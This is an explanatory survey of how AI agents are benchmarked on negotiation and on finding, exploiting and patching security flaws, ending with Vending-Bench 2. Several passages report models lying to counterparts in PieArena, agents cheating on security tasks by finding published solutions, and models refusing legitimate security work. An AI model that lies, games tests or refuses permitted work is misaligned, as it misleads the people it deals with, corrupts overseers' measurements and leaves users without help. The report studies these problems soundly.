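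All 13 models won less, by 0.9 to 6.3 percentage points, from counterparts whose messages contained useful information about their stance than from those whose messages contained little. Zhang and colleagues think models concede too much to friendly messages and handle pressure badly. If so, a shop's agent might pay a supplier more just because its messages are friendly.

### From share of surplus to cash

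TERMS-Bench also has a version scored in dollars. It gives each negotiation a resale value, delivery costs and an order size, so that the agreed price determines the profit. Over 192 scenarios, Claude Opus 4.6 earned $68,592, compared with $48,776 for the best fixed rule, but still missed 29 percent of the available profit. GPT-4o-mini missed 80 percent. It walked away from two thirds of the negotiations and lost money on about a third of the deals it closed.

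Another version, by Zhang and colleagues, links the negotiations. The agent starts with $100 and deals with a fixed pool of suppliers for 50 periods, carrying its cash forward. It pays a fixed cost for each period and a further cost for each round of haggling, and the session ends if it runs out of money.

Seven models each went through four of these sessions. GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 had won almost the same share of the surplus in the main test, 60.6 and 60.1 percent. In the linked version, GPT-5.5 was one of five models that never went bankrupt and finished with between $380 and $443 on average. Grok went bankrupt once and finished with $110 on average. The bankruptcy doesn't explain the whole difference, because if that session ended at about zero, Grok's other three still averaged only about $150.

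This result is a small but direct reason for caution about predicting business results from a bargaining score. The linked version requires little beyond bargaining, since the agent has no stock to manage between periods, yet two models with nearly equal bargaining scores finished far apart in it. Four sessions per model are too few to say how often this would happen. The models that did best in the main test finished in the top five, so the score was still of some use as a predictor.

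### Another language model as the counterpart

Unlike a language model, the scripted bargaining partner in TERMS-Bench cannot respond to an agent's arguments, which is a serious limitation. Its rule depends only on the hidden type, the prices offered and the time left, so an agent that explains why a lower price is fair gets the same response as one that just names the price.

Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* uses such a counterpart for two tasks in which the agent acts for a user. In the marketplace task, the agent buys one product from a seller whose opening price is always above the buyer's limit. In the calendar task, it arranges a meeting with another person's agent. The user has scored each time slot between 0 and 1, and the other person's preferences are the reverse. At least three slots are free for both people, but the first request always conflicts with an event in the user's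 calendar.

Microsoft's researchers score the result and the process separately. The score for the result, outcome optimality, is the share of the available value that the agent gets for its user. In the marketplace, the available value is the surplus. In the calendar task, if the user values the three free slots at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, a meeting in the 0.6 slot scores (0.6 − 0.3) / (0.9 − 0.3) = 0.5.

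Due diligence is the proportion of the agent's decisions that match those of a simple reference program. That program gathers the relevant information, opens with the user's preferred option and concedes only after trying better ones. An agent that accepts the first offer without checking anything may get a good result by luck, but it would score low on due diligence.

Microsoft tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, each against a separate copy of Gemini 3 Flash. All four completed nearly all the tasks. Each model scored at least 0.5 on both measures in more than half of the calendar tasks, and Gemini did so in 90 percent. In the marketplace, all four paid close to their limit, so they won almost none of the surplus. GPT-4.1 scored below 0.5 on both measures in 95 percent of the purchases. The other three mostly followed a sensible process but got a poor price in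 about 90 percent of the purchases.

Telling the agents to consult every source and push for the best outcome for the user raised GPT-5.4's score by 0.21 in the calendar task and 0.12 in the marketplace, but hardly changed GPT-4.1's. A low bargaining score may therefore partly reflect a lack of instructions to bargain hard, but even with these instructions, the agents left most of the value unclaimed.

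The reference program has a weakness as a standard because it reflects one idea of what a competent negotiator does. An agent that got good prices using a different method would lose marks for the difference. The marketplace results also show that following the procedure is not enough to get a good price.

Testing every agent against the same seller model keeps the comparison fair, but the results might change with a different seller. A tournament in which every model negotiates with every other avoids relying on one opponent. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* points out that such a tournament can also reveal which models get their opponents to accept deals worse than no deal, which a test with a single opponent cannot. However, each model's score in a tournament depends on which other models are included.

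### People as the counterpart

In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) had business students who had just taken a negotiation course bargain with GPT-5, a model from 2025. In a property sale where price was the only issue, GPT-5 won an average of 60.3 percent of the surplus over 68 sessions. The students were always the sellers, however, so part of GPT-5's lead might come from an advantage in being the buyer.

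The second exercise was a negotiation over a job offer with several terms, and the students had extra coaching in that kind of negotiation. They won 53.8 percent of the surplus and GPT-5 won 46.2 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance with only 40 sessions. GPT-5 did not repeat its clear lead from the price negotiation, and the coaching may be partly why.

Zhu and colleagues also measured how much value two negotiators of the same kind create together in another job negotiation. The 23 pairs of students reached 87 percent of the maximum on average. Pairs of GPT-5 agents reached 96 percent, and pairs of Claude Opus 4.5 agents reached 80 percent. Bargaining scores, like coding scores, depend partly on the harness. One that made the agents track the other side's interests and plan each round raised Opus 4.5's score to 90 percent but hardly changed GPT-5's.

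Sessions with people are slow to collect, so *PieArena* tested only one model against humans but compared 13 against each other. Language models can stand in for people, but this can overstate how well an agent performs. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) reports that customer service agents completed 63.6 percent of tasks with real customers but up to 77.8 percent with simulated ones. The simulated customers were politer, wrote longer messages and volunteered all the relevant information at the start, which a real supplier is unlikely to do in a negotiation.

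People and language models also bargain differently. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), humans made concessions out of a sense of fairness, while language models bargained cautiously and accepted most offers. Agents built on a statistical model of the game bargained aggressively and often refused offers. Total surplus can be similar despite these differences, so a model that matches human results on average is not necessarily a good substitute for a human counterpart. People may also want something other than the largest share. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) found that models' default strategies often differed from what people prefer.

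### Whether results carry over to a new counterpart

Zhang and colleagues repeated their test on 11 models, using price histories of 831 products sold on Amazon. The rank correlation between the two versions was 0.90, which is good evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on invented prices. But the counterpart followed the same rules in both versions, so the result doesn't show whether the ranking would hold against a different counterpart. The researchers name tests with humans as a next step.

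GPT-5.4 has played the buyer against three different sellers. It won 53 percent of the surplus from the scripted seller in TERMS-Bench and almost none from Gemini 3 Flash in Microsoft's marketplace. Against another GPT-5.4, it earned a reward of 0.18 in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), where a buyer that does badly can get a negative reward. The tests also differ in their instructions and scoring, but one could not have predicted the second or third result from the first.

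More encouragingly, the study's researchers also trained a much smaller model, with 30 billion parameters, to act as a buyer, then tested it against the GPT-5.4 seller, which it had not met in training. It earned 0.41, up from −0.27 before training and more than twice what GPT-5.4 earned as a buyer. The training therefore worked against at least one new opponent. But the model closed only 75 percent of its deals, and a shop that badly needs stock might prefer a weaker bargainer that reliably buys.

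Strategies designed for one type of opponent can fail against others. *Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE* (2026) describes an entry in a competition of economic games played in natural language. Its developers calculated optimal strategies under certain assumptions about the opponent, but these strategies often lost when opponents behaved unexpectedly. Performance declined smoothly as opponents departed further from the assumptions. This suggests that a score earned against a scripted opponent might hold up reasonably well against similar opponents and less well against unusual ones.

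Competition can matter more than the counterpart's negotiating style. In *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us*, de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues (2026) simulated a freight market in which carriers negotiate with several shippers at once. A matching procedure then decides who works with whom, so a carrier can agree on a price and still lose the job to a cheaper rival. One carrier program, trained only in one-to-one negotiations, got work 62 percent of the time when the market was balanced but only 16 percent when shippers were scarce. When carriers were scarce, it earned more than any of its rivals.

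Training a second program in a competitive market solved that problem. As a carrier, it got work over 90 percent of the time in all three conditions, but it still had the larger problem of earning much less per job than the best programs. The language models in this study lost significantly to the two strongest programs in 32 of 36 comparisons and won none. These results are weak evidence about today's leading models, because the study tested only older open models with at most 72 billion parameters.

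*[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games* (2026), an attempt to reproduce an earlier benchmark, reports that even among games of the same kind, one that is hard for one model may be easy for another. A single game is therefore a weak basis for ranking models at negotiation in general, let alone at running a business.

### Bluffing, bidding and bargaining in one game

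A single test might be enough if agents that were strong in one part of negotiation were also strong in the others. *Cattle Trade* (Müller and Müller, 2026) tests several parts together by having agents play a four-player card game. Players try to collect complete sets of four animals. A player's final score is the total value of their sets multiplied by the number of sets, so three sets with a total value of 1,250 points score 3,750, while two with a total value of 1,800 score 3,600.

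Players get animals in two ways. On each turn, the active player can auction a card, then either accept the highest bid or pay that amount to keep the card. Or the player can challenge someone who holds the same kind of animal by placing money cards face down. The opponent can take the money unseen and give up the animal, or make a hidden counter-offer, in which case the higher offer wins. Some money cards are worth nothing, so players can bluff. The game lasts 50 to 60 turns, and a player who spends too much early will have nothing left for later auctions and challenges.

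Müller and Müller ran 242 games with seven inexpensive language models and three simple programs. Only Gemini 3 Flash clearly outplayed all three programs. One program, which only kept count of everyone's cards and money, ranked above six of the seven models. The table compares the models' ratings in the game with one of their habits and with two outside rankings: Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks.

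| Model | Rating in Cattle Trade | Auctions with a bid above own cash | Chatbot Arena | Artificial Analysis index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.1 | 0% | 1474 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 28.0 | 0.35% | 1439 | 34 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.4 | 0.43% | 1453 | 43 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 23.9 | 0.49% | 1423 | 42 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 22.6 | 0.47% | 1406 | 44 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.8 | 0.87% | 1408 | 37 |
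| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 20.5 | 1.20% | 1380 | not listed |

Agents that bargained more precisely did not tend to win more. Müller and Müller measured how much each agent overpaid when it won a challenge with competing offers. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Nano overpaid the least, but they ranked fifth and sixth among the seven models. The two strongest programs overpaid more but won more games because they were better at completing sets. Frequent bluffing did not distinguish strong players from weak ones either, since the best program bluffed in 27 percent of its offers and the worst model in 26 percent.

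Getting value for money seems to have mattered most. The agents with the highest ratings generally scored the most points per coin spent, although this measure includes the final score, so agents that score well will tend to look efficient. The share of auctions in which an agent bid more money than it had is a cleaner measure. Ranking the seven models by this share gives almost exactly the reverse of their order by rating, with a rank correlation of −0.96. Avoiding such bids was not enough to do well, since the most cautious program never made one and still ranked eighth of ten.

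A general score can look like a strong or weak predictor of success in the game, depending on which one a buyer checks. The models' ratings in the game have a rank correlation of 0.93 with Chatbot Arena, but only 0.26 with the Artificial Analysis index, which lacks one of the models. Settings may explain part of the difference, because the index used high reasoning effort for some models and the game used low effort for all. Both figures are also very uncertain because they cover only six or seven models.

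*SocialGym* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) found a similar lack of agreement across 22 games and ten mostly small models. In bluffing games, the 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 came third and the 27-billion-parameter version came last. Models' ratings in economic games, which include bargaining, had a rank correlation of −0.05 with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. For games about uncovering hidden opponents, the correlation was 0.81. The near-zero correlation is evidence against the idea that a general factor explains performance on everything, but it isn't decisive, because with ten models a true correlation of 0.5 could quite often produce a figure near zero.

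The games' scoring rules may be part of the explanation. In *SocialGym*'s bargaining game, GPT-5-mini accepted 81 percent of the offers that gave it less than half, while GPT-4o rejected 78 percent of such offers. The game counts only who ends up with more, so accepting one of these offers means losing. But accepting earns some money and rejecting earns none, so a shop owner would usually prefer an agent that accepts.

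### Honesty and long relationships

Most of these tests end when the two sides agree on a price. The goods always exist, match their description and arrive, so an agent that checks a supplier's record before paying gets the same score as one that never does, and an agent that would pay a fraudster loses nothing. Microsoft comes closer to testing for dishonesty by adding counterparts that try to manipulate the agent or extract private information. In the calendar task, every model except Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely refused to deal with them, and results for users became much worse. But these tests measure whether agents resist pressure, and a supplier who sounds honest could take the money and send nothing without applying any.

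In *PieArena*, AI judges found lies by Gemini 3 Pro in 40 percent of cases and by Grok 4 in 11 percent. Lying was more common in negotiations over price alone, where claims about costs or rival offers are hard to check. The judges found lies by Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 50 percent of these negotiations, compared with 23 percent of those over several issues. Zhu and colleagues found that models won about 2 percentage points more of the surplus for each standard deviation by which they lied more than their opponents. Models that left a better impression won less, by a similar amount.

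A test that scores only the share of surplus in a single deal slightly rewards lying, even though lying could drive away a business's suppliers. A supplier who has caught the agent lying may charge more next time or refuse to sell. Microsoft acknowledges that its tasks treat each encounter as independent, with no reputation or trust carried forward. The linked version of TERMS-Bench brings back the same suppliers, but they follow their pricing rules whatever the agent has told them.

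An agent that deals with the same party repeatedly also has to learn whether to believe that party. Part of the GLEE entry at first judged each round separately. This was right for product quality, which changed independently from round to round, but it worked badly against dishonest opponents, who tended to stay dishonest. *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026) likewise argues that a fixed strategy can fall arbitrarily far short in repeated negotiations, where an agent could adapt to its opponent. Supplier bargaining in Vending-Bench 2, enterprise sales in CEO-Bench and trials in which agents trade real goods reintroduce these problems, but they make it harder to separate bargaining skill from other influences on the results.

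## Controlled tests of finding security vulnerabilities

Security tests are easier to grade objectively than negotiation tests, because a program can often check an agent's work by running the software. But security work includes several different jobs, and an agent that does well at one may do badly at another.

### Four jobs under one name

Suppose a shop's website has a flaw that lets a customer collect someone else's refund. A suite could give an agent any of these jobs:

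| Job | What the agent usually gets | What it has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | The software, with no hint about the flaw | Find the flaw |
| Reproduce | The software and a description of the flaw | Produce an input that triggers the flaw |
| Exploit | A running copy in a sandbox, often with a description | Cause real damage there, such as moving test money |
| Patch | The software, often with a description | Remove the flaw and keep everything else working |

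A sandbox is an isolated copy of a system, so an attack on it does no harm elsewhere. Exploiting a flaw in the sandbox proves that the flaw is real.

A shop owner mainly needs detection and patching. Detection is the hardest job to grade, because an agent may report a real flaw that isn't on the suite's list. Grading a patch requires checking both that the flaw is gone and that the rest of the software still works. Without the second check, an agent could pass by deleting the feature that contains the flaw, such as the shop's refund page. According to *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), the patching task in an earlier suite, SEC-bench, doesn't test whether the software still works.

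Adding the second check can make a big difference to scores. The security company Endor Labs tests whether agents can fix flaws in real code without breaking it. Claude Fable 5 scored 59.8 percent for working code but only 19.0 percent for security. Anthropic had reported strong results for the model on other security tests, but Endor Labs says those tests mostly measured how well it could reproduce flaws and carry out attacks.

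### CyberGym: reproducing known flaws

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) collects 1,507 past flaws from 188 widely used programs. Google's automated testing service found all of them, and most are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes data in the wrong place. In the main task, the agent gets a short description of a flaw and the program's code from before the fix. It has to write an input that triggers the flaw, and it can try repeatedly.

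The grader runs this input on the versions of the program from before and after the fix. The input must crash the old version but not the new one, which shows that the agent triggered the described flaw and not another. Human experts take about five hours to reproduce a known flaw from a public report.

In mid-2025, Claude Sonnet 4 reproduced 17.9 percent of the flaws in *CyberGym*, the most of any model in the main comparison. Claude Opus 4.5 later scored 51 percent, Claude Opus 4.6 67 percent and Claude Mythos Preview 83 percent. depthfirst's *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1* reports that several companies now claim more than 90 percent.

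The main task is therefore no longer very useful for comparing the best agents. depthfirst, a security company, found that some of the remaining failures come from flaws in the benchmark, such as a description that doesn't match the fix. The difference between 90 and 95 percent may show only that a developer has tuned its agent to the test. According to Epoch AI, scores on many of the benchmarks first used to compare GPT-5.5 with Mythos Preview were close to the maximum, so they didn't show how much better Mythos Preview was at developing exploits.

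Scores also depend on whether the agent is given a description of the flaw. GPT-4.1 reproduced about 9 percent of the flaws with a description and only 3.5 percent without one. A shop owner who asks an agent to check a website usually can't describe the flaw in advance.

Some evidence suggests that the score predicts how well a model finds flaws without a description. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 look for unknown flaws in 431 current programs. GPT-5 found 22 and GPT-4.1 found seven. GPT-5 had also done better at reproducing known flaws, reproducing 22 percent of them in a smaller sample when it reasoned at length, but this is a comparison of only two models.

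Skill at general software repair was a poor guide to performance on CyberGym. Three models trained for such repair had done well on SWE-bench, a test of fixing ordinary bugs, but reproduced at most 2 percent of the security flaws in CyberGym. All three were fairly small, so the result may reflect narrow training more than coding ability in general. Still, a buyer who chose among the models by their SWE-bench scores could have picked a poor one for security work.

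### EVMbench: finding flaws and exploiting them

OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm released EVMbench, their benchmark suite for smart contracts, in February 2026. Most of the vulnerabilities in the benchmark come from Code4rena competitions, in which independent auditors have a fixed period to find flaws. A few come from security reviews of Tempo, a blockchain for payments.

The suite has three modes. In detect mode, the agent writes an audit report, and a language model judges which of the known flaws the report identifies. In patch mode, the agent edits the contract so that the known attacks fail but the original tests still pass. In exploit mode, the agent tries to take funds from contracts on a private test blockchain, and a program checks the balances afterwards.

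The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities* reports the best scores at the benchmark's launch. Claude Opus 4.6 detected 45.6 percent of the vulnerabilities, while GPT-5.3-Codex patched 41.5 percent and exploited 72 percent. OpenAI now lists GPT-5.3-Codex's exploit score as 71.0 percent, compared with 33.3 percent for GPT-5, which is about six months older.

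OpenAI suggests that detection lagged because its goal is less clear. In exploit mode, the agent can keep trying until the money is gone, but in detect mode it sometimes stops after finding one of several flaws. Tests with hints suggest that finding the flaw was a large part of the difficulty. In *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026) note that hints raised one agent's exploit score from 65.2 to 95.7 percent, and that GPT-5.2 patched 90.2 percent of flaws when told which mechanism was broken.

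The launch scores for detecting and exploiting are not directly comparable, because detect mode covered all 120 flaws in the original suite, while exploit mode covered a selected 24. Some of the difference between 46 and 72 percent may therefore come from the choice of flaws.

Peng and colleagues reran both modes in March 2026 with more models and harnesses. Claude Opus 4.6 again detected the most, at 47.5 percent, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 now had the best exploit score, at 61.1 percent. GPT-5.3-Codex, which had led at launch, scored between 41 and 50 percent, depending on how much it reasoned.

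The detection scores did not predict the exploit scores. Fifteen combinations of model, harness and reasoning setting appear in both of Peng and colleagues' tables, and the rank correlation between their two scores is about −0.2. Gemini 3 Pro detected the fewest flaws but tied for fourth at exploiting them. Averaging the scores for each model leaves eight models and a correlation close to zero. Most combinations had only one run, and there were few flaws to exploit, so luck probably weakened the relationship. But a buyer could not have used one score to choose an agent for the other job, even though both scores come from the same suite.

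The harness also affected the results. In five of six comparisons, agents found more flaws with OpenCode, an open-source harness, than with the model developer's own harness, by up to 5 percentage points. Only 2.5 points separate 6th and 13th place in the table, so a 5-point difference can change an agent's rank considerably.

To test whether the results applied outside competitions, Peng and colleagues collected 22 real thefts from smart contracts that happened after mid-February 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 identified the flaw in 13 of the 20 cases where its answer could be graded. None of the five agents tested could exploit any of the 22 flaws for a profit, even with six hours for each. On these contracts, exploiting a flaw was harder than finding it, the opposite of the launch result. Which task is harder seems to depend on the contract, since the real attacks often required several coordinated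 steps across different contracts.

The detection ranking carried over only partly. Across the eight combinations tested on both sets, the rank correlation is about 0.4. Most of the disagreement comes from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which fell from second place to last. Without it, the correlation is about 0.8.

### Nine flaws out of ten

Most of these scores count every flaw equally, but some flaws matter far more than others. Suppose a system has ten flaws with awards totaling $100,000, and one of them is worth $60,000. An agent that finds only that flaw scores 10 percent by count but 60 percent by value, while an agent that finds the other nine scores only 40 percent by value.

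In 2025, Zhang and colleagues tested eight agents on BountyBench, a benchmark they built, and gave them three attempts at each task. Three of the agents each detected two of the 40 flaws (5 percent), but the awards for those flaws came to $1,025 for one agent, $1,350 for another and $2,400 for the third.

The difference was probably much larger for patching. The agent that earned the most, OpenAI's o4-mini in the Codex harness, fixed 90 percent of the flaws, for a total of $14,422 in awards. The largest single award in the suite is $30,485. If fixing a flaw earns the same award as discovering it, the agent must have failed to fix that one, and its score by value was at most 32 percent.

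Awards are an imperfect measure of value because they show what an organisation paid to learn about a flaw, while a shop owner cares about what the flaw could cost. A few large awards can also dominate the total, so a score based on awards depends more on luck than a count of flaws does. MEXC's *OpenAI EVMbench Results* (2026), from a cryptocurrency exchange, lists the awards for the flaws that models detected at EVMbench's launch. Gemini 3 Pro came third with $25,112, behind Claude Opus 4.6 with $37,824 and GPT-5.2 with $31,623, but it found the fewest flaws of all 26 combinations in Peng and colleagues' rerun. It may have found valuable flaws at launch or just had a better run.

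Neither scoring method accounts for false alarms, which cost money because somebody has to check them. Suppose agent A finds nine of the ten flaws and files 90 reports, while agent B finds only the most valuable flaw and files five. If each report costs $200 to check, checking costs $18,000 for A and $1,000 for B.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Value of flaws found | $40,000 | $60,000 |
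| Reports that are correct | 9 of 90 | 1 of 5 |
| Cost of checking reports | $18,000 | $1,000 |
| Value minus checking | $22,000 | $59,000 |

If checking each report cost $500, checking agent A's reports would cost more than its findings were worth. EVMbench would still give agent A the far better score, because it measures recall, the share of known flaws that an agent finds, but not precision, the share of reports that are correct. OpenAI says it has no reliable way to tell whether a report that matches no known flaw is a false alarm or a real flaw that the human auditors missed.

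### Working out a firm's rules

A business-logic vulnerability is a flaw only because it breaks a particular firm's rule, whereas a memory error is a fault in any program. For example, a shop's software might look up an order correctly but display it to a shopper who should not be allowed to see it. To find this kind of vulnerability, an agent has to work out what each user should be allowed to do.

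*Discovery or Memorization?* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces AnonVul, a suite of 132 such flaws from real open-source software. All of them became public between January 2025 and March 2026. The agent gets a test account and a task to do with it. In half of its attempts it can use only the running software, and in the other half it can also read the source code. Each attempt is limited to 20 minutes and $5.

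A hidden monitor inside the software checks whether the agent succeeded. In the shop example, it would confirm that the agent had received someone else's order. Yang and colleagues verified that a known working attack triggers each monitor, but no longer does so once the flaw is fixed. They also reviewed the records of all attempts and found no mistakes by the monitors.

Claude Opus 4.8 did best but succeeded in only 23.1 percent of its attempts. Together, the six agents found 63 of the 132 flaws at least once. The table also shows the most common cause of each agent's failures.

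| Agent | Running software only | With source code | Most common cause of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19.7% | 26.5% | Did not infer the rule (59% of failures) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.9% | 21.2% | Did not infer the rule (49%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.4% | 25.0% | Looked in the wrong place (51%) |
| GLM 5.2 | 13.6% | 21.2% | Lost control of the test (36%) |
| Kimi K2.6 | 4.5% | 6.8% | Lost control of the test (56%) |
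| MiniMax M2.5 | 1.5% | 7.6% | Misjudged its results (28%) |

The ranking changes little when the agents can read the code. The rank correlation is about 0.75, much higher than the correlation between detection and exploitation in EVMbench, perhaps because the agents do the same task on the same flaws with and without the code.

Yang and colleagues assigned each of the 1,353 failures to one of five causes:

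- In 34.59 percent, the agent did not infer the rule. On Gitea, a program for sharing code, GPT-5.4 reported four genuine defects but never worked out that a user with read-only access should not see an unpublished release.
- In 24.24 percent, the agent lost control of the test. On Spree, a program for online shops, GLM 5.2 found the relevant code but spent 106 actions looking up made-up order numbers. It never created an order to test with.
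- In 22.25 percent, the agent looked in the wrong place, often pursuing some other weakness.
- In 14.41 percent, the agent misjudged its results. MiniMax M2.5 once treated a page as proof of access although its text said that access was denied.
- In 4.51 percent, the agent had seen the decisive evidence but did not use it.

Failing to infer the rule accounted for a larger share of failures in the Claude models than in the others, probably because stronger agents make fewer basic mistakes. If so, more coding skill alone may not help them much. Allowing more time did not help much either. On ten flaws that no agent had found, eight of 160 attempts with more time succeeded, and five of those finished within the original limits.

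These results may understate how well an agent could protect its own shop, because an agent that runs a business may already know who is allowed to see orders or issue refunds. They may also overstate it, because Yang and colleagues told every agent to look for a flaw, and an agent busy running a shop might not be reminded to.

AnonVul also gives some idea of how agents differ in false alarms. Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax M2.5 had similar success rates, but 15 of Kimi's 17 findings were right, compared with 12 of about 120 from MiniMax. Some of the remaining findings may have been real flaws, since Yang and colleagues counted only the one they were looking for. Even so, a shop owner would have had far more reports to check from MiniMax.

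### When an agent refuses

Agents sometimes refuse security work, and most tests count a refusal as a failure. In BountyBench, OpenAI's o3 refused 14.1 percent of the time in the Codex harness but only 0.37 percent of the time in the researchers' own harness, where the instructions made clear that the work was legitimate.

Refusals make it hard to tell how good the newest models are. Yang and colleagues tried GPT-6 Astra on their ten hardest flaws, but safeguards blocked all 20 attempts. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says that the public version refuses advanced tasks such as creating exploits, and that OpenAI ran its main security tests with the safeguards off.

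This could explain a strange result on the leaderboard of the testing company Vals AI. GPT-6 Astra ranks 45th with 41 percent, while Qwen 3.8 27B, a small open model, ranks 29th with 68 percent. The listed time is about 4 minutes for Astra and nearly 42 for Qwen, as one would expect if Astra often gave up or refused. A buyer needs to know what the available version will do, while someone estimating a model's danger needs to know what it can do without safeguards, so they need separate scores.

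Recent tests also rank models differently when the models do attempt the work. BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?*, updated on 25 November 2026, tests agents on 100 private websites and web services without giving them the source code. Claude Opus 5 leads with 22 solved, followed by Grok 4.6 with 21. On the Vals AI leaderboard, they rank 32nd and 30th, respectively.

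### Finding a flaw or remembering it

Most test suites use publicly known flaws, which may appear in a model's training data. An agent that recalls a flaw from training gets the same score as one that finds it, but would be much less useful to a company with custom code.

Wang and colleagues tested in CyberGym whether models did better on flaws that became public before their training data ended. They found no significant difference between older and newer flaws for any of the four models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, reproduced 11.9 percent of the older flaws and 12.5 percent of the newer ones. But these models solved few tasks overall, so the result is weak evidence about current models that score above 80 percent.

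OpenAI found a much larger difference with GPT-6 Astra. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working exploits, but only 39.0 percent on a version with flaws from June to August 2026. The older GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 78.5 to 5.5 percent. The new flaws may be harder, so memorization may not explain the whole drop. Astra did better than Sol on both sets, but the old set greatly understated its lead.

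Yang and colleagues made the answers harder to recall by hiding the identity of each program in AnonVul. They changed names, web addresses, version numbers and other details that could give it away. To make sure the problem stayed the same, they replayed a known attack and checked that the flaw was still there and that the official fix still stopped the attack.

For 20 of the flaws, the researchers also ran the agents with the programs' real names restored, and the success rate rose from 21.25 to 40.83 percent. On Copyparty, a file-sharing program, agents succeeded in two of 12 attempts without the name and in all 12 with it. The agents mentioned prior knowledge of the program in 31.3 percent of the attempts with real names, and knowledge of its vulnerabilities in 24.2 percent.

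Some of that increase is legitimate, because knowing how a program normally works is a fair advantage, and a shop that uses popular software would benefit from it. The higher figure may be the better guide for such a shop, and the lower one for a shop with its own code. Names could also mislead agents. In 17 cases, an agent succeeded without the name but failed with it. Chance may explain some of these, since each agent had only one attempt in each condition, but on Gitea, Kimi K2.6 spent its time on old vulnerabilities unrelated to the one in the test.

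### Weak graders and attacks on the test

Even a suite that tests agents on new flaws can give wrong scores if its answer key is wrong. OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that audits smart contracts, reviewed part of EVMbench and concluded that at least four of the flaws it listed as high-severity could not be exploited. In one case, the supposed attack relied on a way of handling numbers that the contract's programming language no longer allows. An agent that correctly ignored all four would have lost more than 3 percentage points.

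The language model that grades EVMbench's audit reports seems to be a smaller problem. Peng and colleagues tested the original grader, GPT-5, on 120 reports that identified the right flaw in slightly different words, and it accepted them all. It also accepted three of 120 wrong reports, and four of 120 wrong reports that began with a statement that they were correct. Two newer models each made one mistake of each kind.

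Agents can also pass tasks without doing the work. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 security tasks and checked every record for cheating, such as searching the web for a published solution. The average pass rate was 41.5 percent, or 26.1 percent excluding passes that involved cheating. Under the strictest instructions not to cheat, the cheating rate fell from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating.

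*Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) sorts such problems into three classes. The article came out of a workshop at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings.

The first class is benchmark vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses in the test that an agent can exploit. An agent may find it easier to break into the place where the answers are stored than to find a subtle flaw in a well-made program. Abdelnabi and colleagues therefore want test designers to use strong isolation and keep the answers out of the agent's reach, instead of trusting it not to cheat. They also suggest planting hidden values that an honest agent would never see, so that repeating one reveals cheating. Before using a test, designers could pay for agents to attack it. If $10,000 worth of attempts fail, cheating is probably not the easiest way to pass.

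Benchmarks suffer from temporal staleness: they gradually lose value as their vulnerabilities become public, developers train on them and new kinds appear. The rapid rise in CyberGym scores may be an example, although better models explain at least some of it. The proposed remedy is to update the tasks regularly. Agents could generate new tasks, but might leave out the kinds of vulnerabilities they themselves overlook. Testing on live systems would keep the tasks current but could cause real damage, and results from different months would be hard to compare. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest combining a fixed set of tasks, to measure progress, with a changing set of recent ones.

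Runtime uncertainty covers everything that can vary or go wrong while the agent works. Its choices differ from run to run, it may find part of the answer online, and the code it writes may contain flaws. For example, an agent could write a faulty testing tool and mistake the tool's crash for a flaw in the program under test. CyberGym guards against this by running the agent's input on the program itself, before and after the fix. For other tests, Abdelnabi and colleagues recommend repeating runs, reporting the worst results as well as the average, and independently monitoring the agent's files, tools and sources. They also found no benchmark that tests whether an agent is both good at security work and safe to deploy, which a firm would want to know before giving it access to customer records or a bank account.

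## Vending-Bench: one simulated shop run for a year

In Vending-Bench 2, an AI agent runs a simulated vending business and is scored on its final bank balance. Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests how AI agents run businesses, created the benchmark. The task does not test security because the agent has no website or other software to protect.

### How a run works

The agent's instructions describe it as Charles Paxton, an AI agent in charge of one outdoor vending machine in San Francisco. It starts with $500 and pays a fee of $2 a day, so an agent that sold nothing would run out of money after 250 days. If the agent misses the fee for more than 10 days in a row, it goes bankrupt and the run ends early.

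The agent has to find its own suppliers by searching the internet for wholesalers, then e-mail them, bargain over prices and place orders. New e-mails arrive overnight. The goods go to a storage space, and the agent uses tools to move them into the machine. Sales depend on the price, the day of the week, the season and the weather. Card payments reach the bank account within a day, but the agent has to collect the cash from the machine.

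Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices, or advertise one deal and then substitute a worse one. Honest suppliers also try to get as much as they can. Deliveries can be late, a trusted supplier can go out of business, and customers can write at any time to demand refunds. Andon Labs once saw GPT-5.1, a model from 2025, pay a supplier before settling the details of the order, and the supplier turned out to have gone out of business.

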